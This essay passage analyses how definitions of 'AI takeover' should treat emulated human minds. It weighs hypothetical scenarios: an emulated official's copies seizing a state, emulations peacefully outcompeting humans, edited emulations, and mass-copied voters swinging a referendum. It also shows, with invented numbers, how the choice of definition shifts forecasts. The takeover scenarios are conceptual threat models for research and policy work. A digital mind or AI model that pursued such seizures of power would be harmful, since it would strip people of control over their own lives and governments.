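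People could also give power to digital minds of either origin. An emulated accountant who asked for wages and a vote would be hard to refuse if her friends believed she was conscious. A court might decide that existing laws already protected her, before any legislature had debated the matter. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected about a third of citizens to favour civil rights for digital minds within a decade of their creation.

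In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that if digital minds can vote and people can mass-produce ones that reliably support a cause, democracies must either regulate their creation or give up the principle of one person, one vote. They add that unregulated competition between digital minds could override the values of existing governments and voters, even if nobody had planned a takeover.

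Emulations could do all the work and still have hardly any economic power. If wages fell towards the cost of computing, as Hanson expects, most emulated workers would save very little. The wealth would go to whoever owned the chips, the rights to a valuable mind or some other scarce resource, and those owners might be biological humans. A definition of AI takeover based on who does the work would wrongly include this case.

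### Why they might not

People fear AI takeover largely because a de novo AI might skillfully pursue a goal that no human would value, and such an AI might have no use for people. Even a brutal human ruler usually wants things that other people understand, such as wealth, loyalty or the triumph of a religion. A future under such a ruler could be terrible, but it would probably still contain people, and some of them might have lives worth living.

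Emulation would make human tyranny worse in one respect. Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies, but an emulated dictator could restore himself from a backup and fill every senior post with copies of himself, so his rule might have no natural end. The two outcomes would then be more alike, but they would still differ because a permanent human tyranny would still be organised around human desires.

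People can already take over a country without emulations, and AI could help them. For example, a general could seize power with an army of obedient robots. Carlsmith distinguishes making AI behave as its designers intend from making its effects good, because the designers may have bad intentions. If the general designed the robots, they would be behaving as their designer intended. This would be a human takeover carried out with AI, and making the robots more obedient would only make it easier.

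The emulated minister is closer to the general than to a misaligned AI. His engineers copied him accurately, and he was ambitious before the scan. Better methods for giving AI the right goals wouldn't have helped, since nobody gave him his goals. The country needed to choose someone else, limit how many copies he could make, divide control of computers and weapons, and require people outside his clan to approve major orders. If forecasters put his coup in the same category as a failure of AI training, a government might fund the wrong research.

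The remedies partly overlap. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running digital minds, both to protect those minds and to watch for dangerous ones. They also point out that an attacker could replace a country's digital population without damaging its computers, and so capture the economy intact. Good computer security would help against both an emulated minister and a misaligned AI, but choosing decent people to emulate would help only against the minister, and training a model differently would help only against the AI.

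Including emulated humans in the definition of AI takeover could also encourage people to mistreat them. If the law treats every digital person as a possible participant in a takeover, denying them wages, votes or protection from deletion becomes easier. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If emulated humans are people with equal status, their becoming a majority looks more like a change in the population than a takeover.

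But the same proposals allow laws to treat them differently for practical reasons. For example, a state might restrict the political power of copies made illegally, because unrestricted votes would reward the crime. One can therefore respect the minister's copies as persons with equal moral status and still deny that they have a right to overthrow the government and rule everyone else.

Whether a definition of AI takeover should include emulated humans depends on its purpose. There is good reason to include them when estimating what will happen to biological humans, because losing to emulated humans could be just as bad as losing to de novo AI. For work on prevention, it makes more sense to keep the two apart, because the causes and many of the remedies differ. Separate names, such as "AI takeover" for de novo AI and "emulation takeover" for emulated humans, would serve both purposes, and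 forecasters could still give a combined total for readers who need one.

### Whether some AIs could be "us"

In definitions of AI takeover, the losing side is usually "humanity" or "us". Sauchelli asks who these words refer to and whether they could include some AIs.

Several well-known writers use "humanity" for more than our species. Sauchelli quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, as saying that the term should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. The philosopher Hilary Greaves holds that it wouldn't in itself be concerning if our descendants evolved into a different species. Sauchelli thinks such writers need an account of "us" that includes some descendants but leaves out dangerous AI.

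He tests two theories of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a living human organism. On this view, neither a non-biological AI nor an emulated human can be one of us, because neither is an organism. An animalist could extend "us" to species descended from ours, but their members would still need living bodies.

Sauchelli imagines the environment deteriorating so badly that people can survive only by replacing everything except their brains, or just the upper parts of their brains, with artificial material. They keep their memories and their friends. An animalist has to say that humanity has become extinct, even if the operation works perfectly for everyone. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree.

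On the psychological approach, we are minds, and we survive if enough of our memories, intentions and character continue. Whether an emulated human is one of us depends on what a mind requires. If consciousness requires living tissue, the emulation is excluded. If it requires only the right organisation, as functionalists believe, emulated humans can be "us", and so perhaps can some de novo AIs with the right kind of mental life.

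This approach also adds a danger to the usual list. If our survival depends on continuity of memory, an event that broke that continuity for everyone would threaten humanity's existence even if it harmed nobody's body. In a world of emulated humans, a faulty software update might quickly do this.

Counting emulated humans as "us" would mean that humanity hadn't lost power to something else if they took over, but it wouldn't make their victims any safer. Sauchelli accepts that if conscious superintelligences were some of us and violently destroyed every member of *Homo sapiens*, it might still be a catastrophe, although it wouldn't be the end of all of us.

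Sauchelli himself doubts that today's kinds of AI could be some of us, because he isn't yet convinced that digital systems can have the sort of consciousness that characterises us. Bostrom and Shulman suggest instead that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, and that waking up as one could be a form of survival, like waking from a coma. A definition of takeover can specify which answer it assumes, but it can't resolve this disagreement about consciousness and survival.

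### Five cases

The table applies four of these definitions to five hypothetical scenarios. In each scenario, the group that gains control ends up with most of the world's power. A coup in one small country wouldn't meet that condition, so the minister's copies go on to dominate other states.

| Case | Any digital mind gains most power | AI not descended from a human mind gains most power | AI with undesirable goals makes the main decisions | Humans lose dominance to other beings |
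|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one official seize a powerful state | Takeover | No takeover | Takeover if emulations are AI and his goals are bad | Yes, if the copies aren't human |
| Emulated workers peacefully outcompete biological humans | Takeover | No takeover | Depends on their goals and on whether they are AI | Yes, if the workers aren't human |
| An edited emulation with changed values takes control | Takeover | Unclear | Takeover if it is AI and its new goals are bad | Probably |
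| A trained imitation of a person takes control | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover if its goals are bad | Yes |
| Everyone uploads by consent | Takeover | No takeover | Probably no takeover | No, if the uploads are human |

If every digital mind counts as AI, all five cases are takeovers. This rule is simple, but it is hard to defend in the last case. If everyone uploads willingly, nobody is left for the uploads to take power from, and people have only changed the hardware they run on.

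The official's coup is the hardest case to classify under a definition based on "disempowerment". Millions of people lose their say in how they live, but if the copies are human, those people have lost it to other humans, as people do under any dictator. Changing the wording to "disempowerment of biological humans" would cover the coup whether or not the copies count as human.

Whether the emulated workers have taken over depends mainly on whether a takeover needs an aggressor, since they may have broken no law and wanted only a job. Under Carlsmith's definition, de novo AIs that did the same would have taken over, because the definition depends on who ends up with power, not how they got it. Anyone who counts peaceful success by de novo AIs as a takeover, but not the same success by emulated humans, is relying entirely on the difference in origin.

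If an edited emulation took over, definitions that exclude emulations would not, read literally, count this as an AI takeover, because the emulation still descends from a human mind. This would hold even if its operators had replaced all its original values. Yet the main reason to exclude emulations is that they start with human goals, and that reason no longer applies once those goals are replaced. The definition in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also allows an emulation to modify itself, as long as it behaves as a human running on a computer would. Such an emulation might change its own values step by step, without an operator's involvement.

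A definition of AI takeover could count emulations as AI unless their important goals still resemble the original person's. But people's goals naturally change as they age, so the definition would have to allow similar changes in an emulation without reclassifying it as AI.

Under the origin test, the trained imitation counts as an AI because it copies the brain's output but not its inner workings. A definition of AI takeover that leaves out AIs descended from human minds must also require a copy of the brain's inner workings. Otherwise it would leave out language models too, since they are trained on human writing.

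That rule would be hard to enforce. After a real takeover, investigators might not be able to tell whether the new ruler was an emulation, a distilled network or a mixture of the two, especially if it controlled the records. A company trying to avoid regulation would also have a reason to call its imitations emulations.

Whether consent makes the last case harmless depends on what people believed when they agreed. According to Scientific American, the biggest risk of uploading is that uploads might not be conscious at all. If everyone uploaded and this turned out to be true, a civilisation could continue with its laws and conversations intact, but nobody would experience any of it. This would still not be a takeover, because nobody would have seized power, but the loss could be greater than in most takeovers.

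### What the choice does to a forecast

The following numbers are invented to show the effect of the definition. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that de novo AI takes control of the world this century, a 1% chance that emulated humans seize it, and a 3% chance that control passes to emulated humans peacefully. At most one of the three can happen.

| What counts as an AI takeover | Calculation | Forecast |
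|---|---|---|
| Control by de novo AI only | 10% | 10% |
| Also a seizure of power by emulated humans | 10% + 1% | 11% |
| Also a peaceful transfer to emulated humans | 10% + 1% + 3% | 14% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. Two people who gave 10% and 14% might argue at length about how dangerous AI is before noticing that they agree about every event.

Averaging forecasts can hide the fact that forecasters read the question differently. Suppose 100 forecasters all hold these beliefs, but 50 read the question in the narrowest way, 30 include seizures by emulated humans, and 20 include everything. Their average is 11.1%, which isn't the right answer under any reading. The spread of their answers would look like uncertainty about the future, although it came entirely from the wording.

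The definition could also change which policy looks safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large emulation programme would reduce the chance of de novo AI taking control from 10% to 7%, because emulated researchers help with safety, but raise the chance of emulated humans seizing control from 1% to 5%. The total risk would rise from 11% to 12%, but a supporter who defined AI takeover to include only de novo AI could still report a large reduction in takeover risk.

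A slightly higher total wouldn't by itself show that the programme was a mistake, because the outcomes may not be equally bad. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. If rule by emulated humans were usually much less harmful than rule by de novo AI, the programme could still be worthwhile. Forecasters could show this difference by estimating both the chance that each outcome happens and the chance that it would be a catastrophe if it did.

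The effect on real forecasts today is probably smaller than in the example with invented numbers. Emulated humans would most likely arrive in a world that already had powerful AI, and they could take control only if that AI hadn't done so first. For a general forecast of AI takeover, the choice of definition may therefore change the total by much less than four percentage points. It matters far more in a forecast that assumes emulation has succeeded, which is the kind a government would need before paying for an emulation programme.

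### What a definition has to state

A usable definition of AI takeover must first state who counts as AI. "Any mind that runs on a computer" is clear but includes emulated humans. "AI that doesn't copy the workings of a particular person's brain" excludes them and correctly counts the trained imitation as AI. A model built from thousands of people's scans copies no particular person, so it would count as AI too. The definition also needs a rule for edited emulations. It might exempt an edited emulation only if independent examiners still recognise its main goals as the original person's.

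A definition of AI takeover also needs to state who counts as human. If everyone has uploaded and a de novo AI then seizes control of the computers they live on, this is clearly an AI takeover as long as emulated humans count as human. If only biological humans count, the AI has nobody to disempower, and the definition misses an extremely bad outcome. A writer who excludes emulated humans from "AI" should therefore check that "humans" includes them, and a writer concerned only with people who have living bodies should say "biological humans".

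The definition also has to state whether consent matters. Carlsmith's 2021 report is about disempowerment that artificial systems impose on people, and he doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. In his exchange with Barnett, by contrast, a lawful and peaceful transfer to de novo AI still counts as a takeover, though not necessarily a bad one. Either approach works, but forecasts made under one can't be compared with forecasts made under the other.

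If consent does matter, the definition has to specify whose. People who choose to upload can agree for themselves, but not on behalf of neighbours who stay biological and later lose their jobs and political influence. A vote might settle the matter, provided that nobody can create extra voters to win it. In a country of 10 million biological adults, someone who made 11 million copies of one supporter could win a referendum on handing power to emulations without persuading anyone. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered the mind that gives it. A definition that exempts transfers by consent should therefore require the agreement of the people who held power beforehand, and fix the list of voters before anyone starts copying.
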